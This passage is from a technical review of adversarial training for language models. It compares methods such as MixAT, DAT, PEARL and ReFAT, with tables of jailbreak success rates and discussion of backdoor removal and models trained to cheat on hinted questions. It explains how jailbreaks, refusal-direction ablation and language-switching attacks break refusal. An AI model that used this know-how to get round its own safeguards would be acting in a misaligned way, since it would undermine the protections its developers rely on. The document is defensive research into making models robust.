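| Embedding attacks only | 67.5 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| Both, in separate batches | 22.5 | 37.5 | 32.8 |
| Embedding attacks on rewordings (MixAT) | 15 | 25 | 40.0 |
| MixAT with some GCG strings | 7.5 | 15 | 47.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from using both kinds of attack, and a smaller part comes from placing the perturbations on top of the rewordings. The difference between 22.5 and 15 per cent is only three of 40 requests, but the order is the same in both models. The protection also extended to attacks absent from training. In Zephyr, PAIR succeeded on 55 per cent of requests after training on embedding attacks alone and on none after MixAT. After MixAT, however, Llama-3 answered fewer than half of the harmless XSTest requests.

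The prompts also have to suit the model as it changes. Preparing all the attacks in advance against the original model raised the attack success rate on Llama-3 from 25 to 52.5 per cent. Too many rewordings could also weaken the model's refusal of plain harmful requests, because it then saw too few plain ones during training.

In the MixAT paper, Dékány and colleagues also tested latent adversarial training. Attacks succeeded on 40 per cent of requests to the Llama-3 model released by Sheshadri and colleagues. Dékány's team could not reproduce that robustness with the published code, and attacks on the version it trained succeeded on 67.5 per cent of requests. That version answered 84.4 per cent of the XSTest requests, compared with 63.6 per cent for the released model, so the two may represent different trade-offs between refusing and answering.

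### Generating the missing prompts

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, generated the missing prompts with LLaDA, a diffusion language model. Unlike an ordinary language model, which writes from left to right, LLaDA can fill in missing words anywhere in a text, so it can start with a harmful answer and supply a request that might have led to it. The team gave it the beginnings of compliant answers to 100 harmful requests and generated 1,000 prompts for each. For each request, they kept the 16 prompts that drew the most harmful responses from the model they wanted to protect, 1,600 in all.

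They then trained the model against embedding attacks that started from these prompts, a method they call distributional adversarial training (DAT). They set ε to infinity for both DAT and the CAT model they compared it with, so only the number of gradient steps limited the attacks. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded against Llama-3 8B. Best-of-N tries many random alterations of a request, and inpainting uses prompts from a diffusion model.

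| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct request | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| MixAT with GCG strings | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Generated prompts, no embedding attacks | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
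| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

CAT set no limit on the size of its perturbations and still failed on 88 per cent of requests. An unlimited attack could in principle turn one prompt's embeddings into those of any other prompt of the same length, but it takes a limited number of steps and finds only some of the bad states. Training corrects only the states the attack finds, so a larger radius does not replace a wider choice of starting prompts.

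Training on generated prompts without embedding attacks also left the model vulnerable. It resisted most inpainting prompts, but Best-of-N succeeded on 88 per cent of requests. Hu and colleagues distinguish prompts that tend to work on many models, because they resemble text that naturally precedes a harmful answer, from prompts that exploit one model's weaknesses. Training on generated prompts protects mainly against the first kind, and training with embedding attacks mainly against the second.

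DAT's advantage comes almost entirely from inpainting, the technique that also produced its training prompts. The success rates of the other four attacks add up to 18 per cent with DAT, 17 per cent with CAT and 10 per cent with MixAT, so together they can have broken at most those shares of requests. DAT was therefore no stronger than its rivals against attacks that none of the methods had learned from in this way. But inpainting prompts are made of real tokens that an attacker could type, and they expose failures that the other attacks missed.

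The same attack, inpainting, exposes failures in MixAT. Attacks broke the version with GCG strings on 15 per cent of requests in the test by Dékány and colleagues, but on 77 per cent in this test. The two teams used different requests and graders, but inpainting alone accounts for the 77 per cent. A worst-case figure over several attacks covers only the attacks tested.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the kind of prompt used in training matters, as well as the number. When they trained on one generated prompt per request, inpainting succeeded on 54 per cent of requests, and when they trained on 16, it succeeded on 22 per cent. When they trained on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 prompts, with training adjusted to give equal helpfulness, it succeeded on 61 per cent, so those 16 prompts gave less protection than one generated prompt.

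They support the method with a bound. Let M be the largest possible loss under attack. For a given harmful answer, let η measure how far the generated prompts differ from the real ones, averaged over answers, where 0 means an identical distribution and 1 means no overlap. The average loss on real prompts then differs from that on generated prompts by at most

$$2M\eta$$

With M = 5 and η = 0.1, for example, the two losses differ by at most 1. The bound gives a precise reason why better generated prompts should help, but it depends on η, which is hard to estimate because the real distribution of harmful requests is hard to measure. If the generator never writes in a certain language or style, η can be large, and low loss on its prompts guarantees little about the loss on real requests.

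### Starting partway through a bad answer

The adversary can also start from a different point in the conversation. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced PEARL, a method that trains a model to recover from the middle of a bad answer. They first taught GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following hints that pointed to a wrong answer. They then cut off some of these cheating answers at random points, let the model continue, and used reinforcement learning to reward it if it still reached the correct answer. The training also included ordinary attempts that started from the question.

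Every starting state here comes from actual text, so the method can reach states deep in a failure while producing only activations that some input could cause. However, it requires examples of the failure, and in this experiment the team also knew the hints.

Before the treatment, GPT-OSS changed 70.3 per cent of its otherwise correct answers to the wrong answer in the hint. Afterwards, the rate was 2.0 per cent, compared with 6.6 per cent after reinforcement learning that always started from the question and 5.9 per cent after training on correct solutions. Adding cut-off answers to the training on correct solutions did not help; the rate was 8.4 per cent. The wider range of starting points therefore seems to have worked because the model had to recover on its own.

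He and colleagues then tested whether the cheating returned after further training. They ran the same test on a second failure, in which models trained on insecure code gave harmful answers to many unrelated questions. PEARL had the lowest relapse rates in most of these tests, and its advantage was clearest for the second failure, which has no trigger that a developer could put into the training data. For Qwen's cheating, where the hints were known, training on correct solutions held up better than PEARL when the team retrained the model on many cheating examples.

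## Choosing the size, shape and place of the perturbation

How much harm a latent adversary can do depends on ε, on how the developer measures a perturbation, on which tokens, units and layers the adversary may change, and on whether the developer caps the size of the change or penalizes it. Two adversaries with the same ε can differ in strength by a factor of thousands.

### Three measures of size

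A developer can measure the size of a perturbation by its L1 norm (the total change), its L2 norm (the length) or its L∞ norm (the largest change to any single unit). A small perturbation δ raises the loss by about g · δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. The table shows the most that an adversary can raise the loss under each norm if the activation has 4,096 units and g has length 1.

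| Norm | Best strategy | Largest rise in the loss | If only one unit matters | If all units matter equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Put the whole change into the most sensitive unit | ε times the largest entry of g | ε | ε/64 |
| L2 | Change each unit in proportion to its slope | ε times the length of g | ε | ε |
| L∞ | Change every unit by the full ε | ε times the sum of the entries' sizes | ε | 64ε |

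An L∞ adversary is therefore 4,096 times as strong as an L1 adversary when the signal is spread evenly. A developer could divide the L∞ limit by 64, so that its longest perturbation is no longer than the L2 adversary's. The L∞ and L2 adversaries would then be equally strong against the evenly spread signal, but the L∞ adversary could change a single important unit by only ε/64. It might therefore fail to trigger a behavior that depends on that unit.

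The L2 norm avoids this guess about how the model stores a signal, since rotating the axes of activation space does not change a vector's length. However, it treats a change of 1 the same whether a unit hardly varies or varies a lot. Casper and colleagues also tried scaling the limit to each unit's standard deviation, a simple form of whitening, and saw no clear difference in results.

### Tokens and units

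A limit on the perturbation's size can apply to each token position separately or to the whole prompt. If the adversary may change each of n positions by up to ε, the combined change can be as large as ε√n. This maximum is 5ε for a request of 25 tokens and 20ε for one of 400, so the adversary is stronger on longer requests even though ε stays the same.

A limit on the whole prompt removes this effect but lets the adversary concentrate its change. For a 100-token request, a limit of 1 per token and a limit of 10 for the whole prompt allow the same combined Euclidean length, but the second lets the adversary change a single position by 10. In Fort's experiments, a change at one position determined more than a hundred tokens, which suggests that concentrating the change makes the adversary much stronger.

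Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* limits the adversary to a tenth of the units in a layer. If the signal is spread evenly, those units contain √0.1, or about 32 per cent, of the gradient's length, so the adversary needs a push about three times as long for the same effect. If only a few units carry the signal, the limit does not weaken the adversary. The limit also depends on the choice of axes. The adversary could not push exactly along a concept that the model stores as one direction across all 4,096 units, even though that concept is no more complicated than one stored in a single unit.

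### Relative budgets

The same ε can be large at one layer and small at another. The relative budget

$$\rho=\frac{\epsilon}{\|h\|}$$

compares it with the length of the activation h. Suppose that the residual stream has length 20 at an early layer and 200 at a late one. An ε of 10 then gives a relative budget of 0.5 at the early layer and 0.05 at the late one. Width matters too. If the numbers in an activation are typically about 1 in size, its length is about 32 with 1,024 units and 64 with 4,096, so moving the same ε to the wider model halves the relative budget.

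The ratio suits transformers because each layer normalises its input before processing it. Making h and δ both ten times as long barely changes the normalised result, so the layer responds mainly to changes in direction. For ρ below 1, the adversary can turn the activation by at most the angle whose sine is ρ, which is about 3 degrees for ρ = 0.05, 6 degrees for 0.1 and 17 degrees for 0.3. A relative budget also prevents the model from resisting the adversary just by making its activations longer, because ε grows with them.

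A perturbation budget that is small relative to the length of the activations can still be too large. Suppose all activations at a layer have a length of about 100 because they share a large common part, while the activations of a bomb request and a cake request are only 10 apart. A relative budget of 0.1 then gives an ε of about 10, which lets the adversary turn one request's activations into the other's. The ratio of ε to the distance between the requests' activations is a better indicator of this problem than the ratio of ε to the activations' length.

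### Which layers, and how many

Jermyn would forbid changes to the last few layers, where it is easiest to force the model to output a particular word. He wanted the number of forbidden layers to stay small as models grow, so that researchers could check those layers with interpretability tools instead. A reader suggested a softer rule, in which changes to later layers use up more of the perturbation budget.

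Casper and colleagues compared layers in DeBERTa-v3-large, a 24-layer language model that they trained to recognise descriptions of people being injured. They set ε to the same share of the activations' length at every layer so that differences in strength wouldn't distort the comparison. Most early layers worked fairly well, and the third worked best. The comparison still isn't entirely fair, because the 21 layers after the third can amplify or cancel a change made there. In Llama-2 7B, attacks on the residual stream consistently worked better than attacks on the vectors that the attention mechanism computes from it.

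Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results by attacking several layers than by attacking one. If the layers in between passed the perturbations on unchanged, their four perturbations of length ε could add up to 4ε. A single limit of ε on the combined L2 norm, split equally, would allow only ε/2 at each layer, or 2ε in total. They report no comparison at equal total strength, so the improvement may come partly from a stronger adversary rather than from attacking several layers.

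### A cap or a price

Instead of capping the perturbation, a developer can make the adversary pay for its size. Jermyn favoured this when readers questioned his cap, and suggested a single loss that combines the size of the Surgeon's edits with the harm they do. In the notation used for the other attacks, the adversary would solve

$$\max_{\delta}\ L(\delta)-\lambda\,c(\delta)$$

where c(δ) is the cost of the perturbation and λ sets the price.

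The form of the penalty on the perturbation's length can determine whether the adversary ever stops. In the earlier example of an attack on the last layer, the difference between the two tokens' output vectors has length 2. Once the second token is well ahead, each further unit of length adds about 2 to the loss, however long the perturbation already is. If the penalty is 1 per unit of length, the loss always grows faster than the penalty, so the adversary never stops. If the penalty is λ/2 times the squared length, it grows at a rate of λ times the current length, so the adversary stops at a length of 2/λ, or 20 for λ = 0.1.

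A penalty on distance lets the adversary go far when doing so raises the loss enough. Take a switch at distance 20 that raises the loss by 10. With the squared penalty and λ = 0.01, flipping it incurs a penalty of only 2, so the adversary still gains by flipping it, whereas a cap of 15 would put the switch out of reach. But the adversary will go just as far to force an arbitrary output that raises the loss by 10. The penalty rules out attacks that raise the loss too little for their distance, but it doesn't distinguish states that inputs can cause from states that they can't. λ is also no easier to choose than ε.

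### Published settings

All the language-model attacks in the table limit the L2 norm of the perturbation. Xhonneux and colleagues express this limit, ε, as a fraction of the average L2 norm of the model's token embeddings.

| Source | Task and model | Where the adversary acts | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Images, ResNet-50 | After the last residual block | Several values, not printed |
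| Casper and colleagues | Injury classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large | Layer 3 of 24 | Several values, not printed |
| Casper and colleagues | Text generation, Llama-2 7B | Layer 4 of 32 | Several values, not printed |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Jailbreaks, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B | Embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 | Chosen by trial, not printed |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Backdoors, five models | Layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 | Chosen by trial, not printed |
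| Xhonneux and colleagues | CAT, Gemma 2B and Phi-3-Mini | Each token embedding | 0.1 in the main text, 0.3 in the list of settings |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | CAT, Mistral-7B and Llama-2 7B | Each token embedding | 0.05 |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | CAT, Zephyr-7B | Each token embedding | 0.075 |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | CAPO, Gemma 2B | Each token embedding | 0.1 |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | CAPO, Phi-3-Mini | Each token embedding | 0.1 in the main text, 0.05 in the list of settings |

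Two of the three papers report no values, so readers can't tell from them whether one team's adversary was stronger than another's. Even when a paper reports ε, the size and number of the attack's steps may set a lower limit. In the attack that Xhonneux and colleagues use, each step changes every number in the embedding by a fixed amount, up or down. For Mistral-7B they list ten steps of 0.0001, which can change each of the embedding's 4,096 numbers by at most 0.001 and move the whole embedding by at most 0.064. The adversary's budget is five per cent of the average embedding's length, so if that length is more than 1.28, the adversary can never use its full budget.

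### Sweeping over ε

Casper and colleagues ran ordinary adversarial training, latent adversarial training and training with random perturbations several times each, using different perturbation budgets ε, and tested each run at several stages of training. Each test gave a point on a chart of ordinary performance against robustness. The points that no other point beats on both measures form the Pareto frontier, which shows the best available compromises.

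For the image classifier, every point on the frontier came from latent training, both for the 18 unfamiliar attacks and for the backdoors. However, ordinary adversarial training was a weak baseline, because in most runs it reduced the model's robustness to the unfamiliar attacks at most of the moments tested.

The results for text were closer. In the injury classifier, latent training improved the area under the frontier by only about 1 per cent more than embedding attacks did, and it was better in the middle of the frontier, where neither measure drops much. In the experiments on making Llama-2 forget undesirable text, latent training did better than the other methods on one dataset. On the other, all the methods had roughly the same trade-off, probably because the desirable and undesirable texts were very similar.

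A frontier combines the best results from many settings, but a developer has to release one model. Choosing its setting requires measuring robustness, but the failures that matter most here are still undiscovered. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that latent adversarial training needs more configuration than ordinary adversarial training, and that the size of the perturbation is hard to interpret or choose in a principled way.

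Xhonneux and colleagues report in their main text that larger perturbation budgets (ε) made their Gemma models more robust but less capable, but their appendix shows the opposite. As ε rises from 0.0125 to 0.1 in the appendix, the loss of the GCG attack falls from 14.9 to almost 0, meaning the attack gets easier, while the MMLU score rises from 0 to about 0.39. A score of 0 is far below chance, so training must have broken that model, and the largest budget would more plausibly do that than the smallest. The appendix has probably reversed the order, but the trend is still weaker evidence than the main text suggests.

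### Measuring what real attacks do

A developer can look at how successful jailbreaks change a model's activations instead of guessing ε. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* does this for Llama-3 8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The team first computed a refusal direction at each layer by subtracting the average activation on 500 harmless instructions from the average on 500 harmful ones. They then attacked the models with 400 harmful requests, using GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN (a genetic algorithm) and human-written jailbreaks. For the attacks that succeeded, they averaged the shift in activations from the plain request to the jailbreak.

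At all but the earliest layers, these shifts pointed well away from refusal, much more consistently than chance would explain. To test whether this caused the harm, the team reran the successful jailbreaks but reset the activation's component along the refusal direction to its usual value for harmful requests. Most of the attacks stopped working.

These measurements concern direction and say nothing about distance, because the similarity measure ignores length. To get a value for ε, one could compute

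$$q(x)=\frac{\|h(x')-h(x)\|}{\|h(x)\|}$$

for each request x and its successful jailbreak x′, and choose a relative budget that covers, say, 95 per cent of the cases. The result would probably be too generous. A jailbreak that wraps a request in a story also moves the activation for reasons that have nothing to do with refusal. Suppose that it moves the activation by 50, of which only 10 lies along the refusal direction. A budget of 50 covers this jailbreak, but it also lets the adversary move 50 along the refusal direction, five times as far as the jailbreak did.

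The training method in the paper, ReFAT, avoids this by fixing the direction. With r̂ for the refusal direction scaled to length 1, it replaces the activation of a harmful request with

$$h'=h-(\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r$$

at every layer, for a randomly chosen share of the harmful examples, and trains the model to refuse anyway. There is no ε to choose. If an activation has a component of 30 along the refusal direction, the perturbation has length 30. The team recomputes the direction every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, so the perturbation follows the model as it changes. The method needs no gradient search and takes only about half as many forward passes again as ordinary fine-tuning.

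The paper also argues that removing the refusal direction is close to the worst possible perturbation. To test this, the researchers added the refusal direction and 99 random directions of equal length to the activations, and ranked them by how much they weakened refusal. Refusal directions taken from the last few layers weakened it more than nearly all the random ones. But random directions are easy to beat in a space of thousands of dimensions, and a perturbation found by gradient descent would have been a harder test.

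On Llama-3, ReFAT reduced the success rate of PAIR from 29.9 to 11.5 per cent and that of GCG from 27.1 to 13.3 per cent. Some GCG attacks still worked because they pushed the model into answering in Italian or in slang. ReFAT had computed the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions, so the adversary in training never imitated such attacks. A budget based on known attacks protects against the features those attacks share, which a new attack may lack.

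The trained model still answered 97.6 per cent of the harmless XSTest questions that sound harmful, but this figure should be treated with caution because the training data included 150 other XSTest questions. In addition, the latent-trained Llama-3 released by Sheshadri and colleagues scored 98.0 per cent on the same test, far more than the MixAT team measured, and ReFAT did much worse on OR-Bench.

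### Tuning on planted failures

A developer can also plant backdoors in a copy of the model, choose the settings that remove them best, and then test these settings on backdoors that weren't used for tuning. This test is essential because results on the tuning backdoors show only how well the search found settings for those particular backdoors.

Some evidence suggests that settings chosen this way transfer poorly. In Casper and colleagues' Llama-2 experiments, latent attacks removed backdoors better than embedding attacks on only one of two datasets. A developer who tuned on that dataset would have chosen the wrong method for the other, even though the backdoors were identical.

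Small test groups are another problem. Suppose a method removes all eight backdoors in the test group. If these were a random sample of all backdoors of that kind, the result would still be compatible with a failure rate of 31 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, because 0.69⁸ is about 0.05. The true uncertainty is larger, because backdoors that researchers plant are not a random sample of the failures that arise by accident. A planted keyword that triggers a nonsense sentence may need a very different ε from a habit the model picked up from millions of web pages.

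### Whether latent attacks predict attacks on inputs

In his talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper (2024) compares latent attacks to load tests in engineering. Just as builders may design a structure to carry five times the greatest load they expect, developers could test a model against changes to its activations or weights that are harsher than anything a user can type. At the time, Casper, Zora Che and others were testing the hypothesis that a model's resistance to such attacks predicts its resistance to unforeseen input attacks.

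The comparison with buildings is limited, because a stronger beam costs more money but doesn't stop the building from carrying small loads. An adversary five times as strong as necessary, however, may be able to turn a harmful request into a harmless one, and then no model can pass the test and still be useful. Latent attacks at strengths that would be harmful in training could still be informative as tests, as long as weaker models fail sooner.

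Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, with a p-value of 0.0075. These figures are consistent with a sample of only four models, because with four points the p-value equals one minus the absolute value of the correlation. All the models were versions of Gemma trained with the same method. Resistance to GCG is also weak evidence of resistance to other attacks. After CAT, GCG succeeded against Mistral-7B on 17.5 per cent of requests and AutoDAN on none, but PAIR succeeded on 77.5 per cent.

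*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* allows a broader comparison because it reports attacks on the same models both by removing the refusal direction and by using prompts. The table gives success rates in per cent for Llama-3 8B.

| Training | Refusal direction removed | PAIR | GCG | Jailbreaks written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 29.9 | 27.1 | 7.1 |
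| Refusal training | 50.8 | 29.1 | 28.3 | 7.2 |
| Latent adversarial training | 45.0 | 20.7 | 9.1 | 6.3 |
| R2D2 | 43.9 | 19.4 | 22.5 | 6.3 |
| CAT | 36.5 | 16.1 | 11.8 | 8.0 |
| ReFAT | 10.4 | 11.5 | 13.3 | 5.5 |

The attack on activations ranks the six models in the same order as PAIR. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, the two rankings differ only in the order of CAT and plain refusal training. This agreement supports the hypothesis more than the correlation of 0.99 does, because the models come from different training methods. But the ranking differs for GCG, where latent adversarial training comes first, and the success rates of the human-written jailbreaks are too close to rank. ReFAT also trains against this attack on activations, so its score of 10.4 per cent is partly due to that training.

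A developer could use a ranking to decide which of two models to trust more, but would still not know what value of ε to choose, because the ranking would not show how large a latent attack a model must withstand to resist a given kind of prompt.

### Budgets that change during training

Jermyn suggested loosening the limits as the model improves, which helps when training moves the model's switch out of the adversary's reach. In the earlier example, training raises the threshold from 4 to 6. An adversary with a fixed cap of 5 then never finds the switch again, but one whose cap grows to 6 does. A reader proposed also improving the adversary along with the model, or giving the adversary more computing time, and Jermyn agreed.

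For a cap based on the model's weights, his simplest bound multiplies the number of units once for every layer. For 4,096 units and only two layers, that is already almost 17 million, so it would hardly restrict the adversary. For a tighter bound, he proposed multiplying the largest eigenvalues of the layers' weight matrices, but eigenvalues can badly underestimate growth. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&10\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

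has no eigenvalue except 0, yet it turns the vector (0, 1) into (10, 0). The largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector, is 10 here and gives a valid bound. Even a valid bound describes the largest activation the weights could produce, which may be far larger than any that text does produce.

Jermyn expected that developers could find the right limits by testing small models, because a Surgeon that wins by brute force probably looks much the same in a model of any size. The evidence on forced outputs gives some reason to doubt this. One free vector can force far more text from Llama-3.1-8B than from the older and smaller Pythia models, so a limit that was safe in a small model may be too high in a newer one, even if it is set relative to the size of the activations.

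A developer could instead adjust ε based on the results of training, raising it whenever the adversary has failed for several hundred steps and lowering it when performance on harmless requests begins to drop. The developer would then no longer mistake the adversary's constant failure for successful training, because that failure would trigger a stronger attack. This schedule would depend heavily on the choice of harmless requests. If they were all general conversation, the schedule could keep raising ε long after the model had begun to refuse questions about how to kill a computer process.

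## Keeping perturbed states plausible

A budget limits how far the adversary may move an activation, but not where the activation ends up. In the earlier example with three numbers, the budget could not exclude a text that is in two languages at once while still allowing an English text with the trigger. Several methods try to distinguish such states by comparing them with the activations of real text. The simplest cut off extreme values, and the most elaborate train a second neural network to learn what activations normally look like.

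### Clipping and scaling

When Casper and colleagues clip a perturbed activation, they reset any number outside the current batch's range to the nearer end of that range. Their description could mean either one range for the whole layer or a separate range for each unit. If one unit runs from −300 to 300 and the rest from −1 to 1, a single range lets the adversary set every unit to 300. Separate ranges prevent this, but they also stop the adversary from changing any unit whose value is constant across the batch.

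Even a separate range for each unit permits activations much farther from the average than real ones. Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent units, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the batch contains 1,000 activations. The highest value of each unit is then typically about 3.2. A real activation lies about √4096 = 64 from the average, but the corner of the permitted box, where every unit is at its maximum, lies about 205 away. The box also grows with the batch. With a million activations, the typical maximum is about 4.9, although extreme states are no more plausible.

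The scaled limit that Casper and colleagues tried measures the perturbation in standard deviations. With σ for the list of the units' standard deviations in the batch and σ_min for a minimum value, the adversary produces

$$h'=h+\max(\sigma,\sigma_{\min})\,\delta,\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$$

where the multiplication is unit by unit. The minimum gives the adversary some freedom even in units that hardly vary. (The formula in the paper applies the minimum to the product σδ instead. Taken literally, that would stop the adversary from ever lowering a unit, so it is probably a slip.)

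One possible reason this scaling made no clear difference is that the units of a layer vary by similar amounts. Scaling would then do little more than change ε, and the team was already trying several values of ε. Another possible reason is that scaling, like clipping, treats each unit separately. Neither method prevents English and French from both being switched on, since each is normal on its own.

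### Whitening

Suppose two units each have a standard deviation of 1 and are almost always equal (correlation 0.99). Scaling each unit by its standard deviation changes nothing, because both are already 1. But the activations have a standard deviation of 1.41 in the direction where both units rise together and only 0.1 in the direction where one rises and the other falls. A perturbation that pulls the units apart is therefore far more unusual than one of the same size that moves them together.

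Whitening takes this into account. Let μ be the average activation over a reference set of texts and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how every pair of units varies together. Principal component analysis (PCA) splits the matrix into

$$\Sigma=U\Lambda U^{\top}$$

where the columns of U are perpendicular directions and Λ contains the variance along each of them. The whitened activation is

$$z=\Lambda^{-1/2}U^{\top}(h-\mu)$$

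which varies by one standard deviation in every direction. The adversary chooses a change ζ to z with a length of at most ε, and the model receives

$$h'=h+U\Lambda^{1/2}\zeta$$

If activations have standard deviations of 10 and 1 along two directions, an ordinary ball of radius 5 lets the adversary move 5 in either direction, which is 0.5 standard deviations in the first but 5 in the second. A whitened ball of radius 2 lets it move 20 in the first direction and 2 in the second, which is 2 standard deviations in each.

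Whitening can also exclude the state that represents two languages at once. If half of the reference texts are in English and half in French, the first two numbers of the activation always add up to 1. Their sum has no variance, so the adversary cannot raise one without lowering the other. It can still turn English into French with the change (−1, 1, 0). This change has length 1.41 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.71, so its whitened length is 2.

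The radius remains hard to choose. With 4,096 directions, a typical activation has a whitened distance of 64 from the average, and two unrelated activations are about 90 apart. A radius of 2 is therefore only a small fraction of the distance between two real texts. Raising the radius to 64 covers much more of that distance, but it also lets the adversary move an activation 64 standard deviations in a single direction, which no real text is likely to do.

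### Whitened attacks on Harry Potter

Sheshadri and colleagues tested whitening in their Harry Potter experiment, which used Llama-2 7B. They trained the model to predict rewritten passages with generic content and trained it away from the originals, while the adversary made the originals easier to predict. For the whitened version, they applied PCA to activations from both kinds of passage. They hoped the attacks would then act on coherent features, changing whether the model recognised Harry Potter without destroying the meaning of the text.

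Forgetting was measured by how often the model's continuations contained details from the books. The prompts were in Spanish, used a jailbreak, or included a summary or an excerpt of the story. Lower scores in the last four columns mean better forgetting.

| Training | MMLU | Spanish | Jailbreak | Summary | Excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.467 | 0.683 | 0.463 | 0.575 | 0.705 |
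| Main experiment, no adversary | 0.456 | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.116 | 0.032 |
| Main experiment, ordinary latent attacks | 0.439 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.028 |
| Second experiment, no adversary | 0.432 | 0.043 | 0.052 | 0.130 | 0.095 |
| Second experiment, whitened latent attacks | 0.440 | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.119 | 0.083 |

The whitened adversary contributed much less to forgetting. Ordinary attacks reduced the score on prompts with a summary by two thirds, while whitened attacks reduced it by less than a tenth. Compared with training without an adversary, the MMLU score fell by 0.017 in the main experiment and rose by 0.008 in the second, but the final scores were almost the same. Whitening appears better on MMLU because the score without an adversary was lower in the second experiment.

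The experiments differed in more than whitening. In the second, the team also used a low-rank adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. The team also ran an older forgetting method that has no adversary and so nothing to whiten. After that method, the MMLU score was 0.463 in the main experiment but 0.437 in the second, so something besides whitening affected the results, most likely the adapter. Isolating the effect of whitening would require comparing whitened and ordinary attacks with the same adapter.

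### Learning the shape of real activations

Whitening treats real activations as one cloud around their average. Suppose the activations for the seven days of the week lie on a circle instead. Their average is the centre of the circle, so the centre is the most typical state by the whitened distance, although no day produces it. Excluding the centre would require a more flexible description of the activations.

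Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, learn such a description from one billion activations, which they collected from a middle layer of Llama models reading web pages. Their network, called GLP (for generative latent prior), is a diffusion model, meaning that it learns to remove noise. In training, the team mixes a real activation z₀ with random noise n,

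$$z_t=(1-t)\,z_0+t\,n$$

where t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (nothing but noise), and the network learns to predict n − z₀ from the mixture. Starting from pure noise and following its predictions back to t = 0 gives a new artificial activation.

GLP can also repair an activation that steering has pushed too far:

1. Rescale the steered activation so that each unit has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over real text.
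2. Mix it with an equal amount of noise, which corresponds to t = 0.5.
3. Remove the noise in 20 steps.
4. Undo the rescaling.

The noise hides the activation's details but leaves much of its content intact, and GLP replaces those details with normal ones. More noise lets GLP make larger corrections but preserves less of the original activation.

Luo and colleagues steered Llama 8B towards 500 randomly chosen concepts. With the repair, the model expressed the concepts more strongly at the same level of fluency. For a concept about scientific testing, steering alone made the model repeat "the determination of the method for" over and over, while with the repair it wrote a readable sentence about official testing methods. The repair gave a similar benefit when they steered the chat version of the model towards three personality traits. For the trait "evil", a steering strength of 3 with the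 repair gave the same fluency as a strength of 2 without it. Steering often required a large change to the activation, with a steering vector at least as long as the activation itself.

It is less clear how realistic GLP's activations are. Luo and colleagues call them nearly indistinguishable from real ones, partly because the two sets overlap when plotted along their two main directions. They also use the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and covariances of two sets. For Llama 1B, the best GLP scored 0.53, close to the 0.22 between two samples of real activations. For Llama 8B, GLP scored 5.93, compared with 2.60 between real samples. Even a distance of zero would not prove that the activations are realistic, since in experiments by Finlayson and colleagues, artificial activations with the same averages and covariances as real ones still behaved differently.

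A better test is to run the language model on the restored activations and measure its prediction loss. When the team added noise to Llama 8B's activations on ordinary text and removed it with GLP, the loss rose by only 0.05. Reconstructions by a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds activations from a limited number of learned features, raised it by 0.20. Larger GLPs trained with more computing power also restored activations better. However, halving the gap between GLP's own training loss and the team's estimate of the lowest achievable loss takes sixty times as much computing power.

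In latent adversarial training, a developer could apply the repair after each gradient step of the attack. Luo and colleagues tested only steering and concept detection, and using the repair in adversarial training would raise several problems, including the added computation. The GLP for Llama 8B has 3.4 billion weights, so the 20 steps of one repair take about as much computation as eight or nine passes through Llama, and an attack may need dozens of repairs.

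GLP also handles each token position separately. An adversary could therefore give every position a normal activation, such as one from a text about cake at the third word and one from a text about divorce at the fourth, even though the whole sequence would not resemble any text. Finally, a steering vector is fixed in advance, but an adversary would search for perturbations that the repair doesn't remove. It would probably find activations that GLP should correct but doesn't.

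### Realistic attacks on images

More evidence comes from image classifiers, which researchers have trained against realistic attacks. For *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) generated pictures of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, stretched and rotated. Because they had built the generator, they knew exactly which pictures it could produce. They call this set the manifold.

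An ordinary attack, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3, moved images off the manifold almost at a right angle. The image on the manifold closest to the attacked one was nearly always the original, so almost all of the perturbation was implausible noise.

For a realistic attack, the team left the pixels alone and changed the generator's settings. With z for the settings that produce a picture, "dec" for the generator and F for the classifier, the adversary solves

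$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta}\ L\big(F(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big)$$

where η is its budget. Such attacks were harder to find, but they existed. On handwritten characters, one of them removed the tail of an 8. They behaved like ordinary mistakes, becoming rarer as the classifier saw more training pictures, and training against them improved accuracy on normal test pictures, most of all when training data were scarce.

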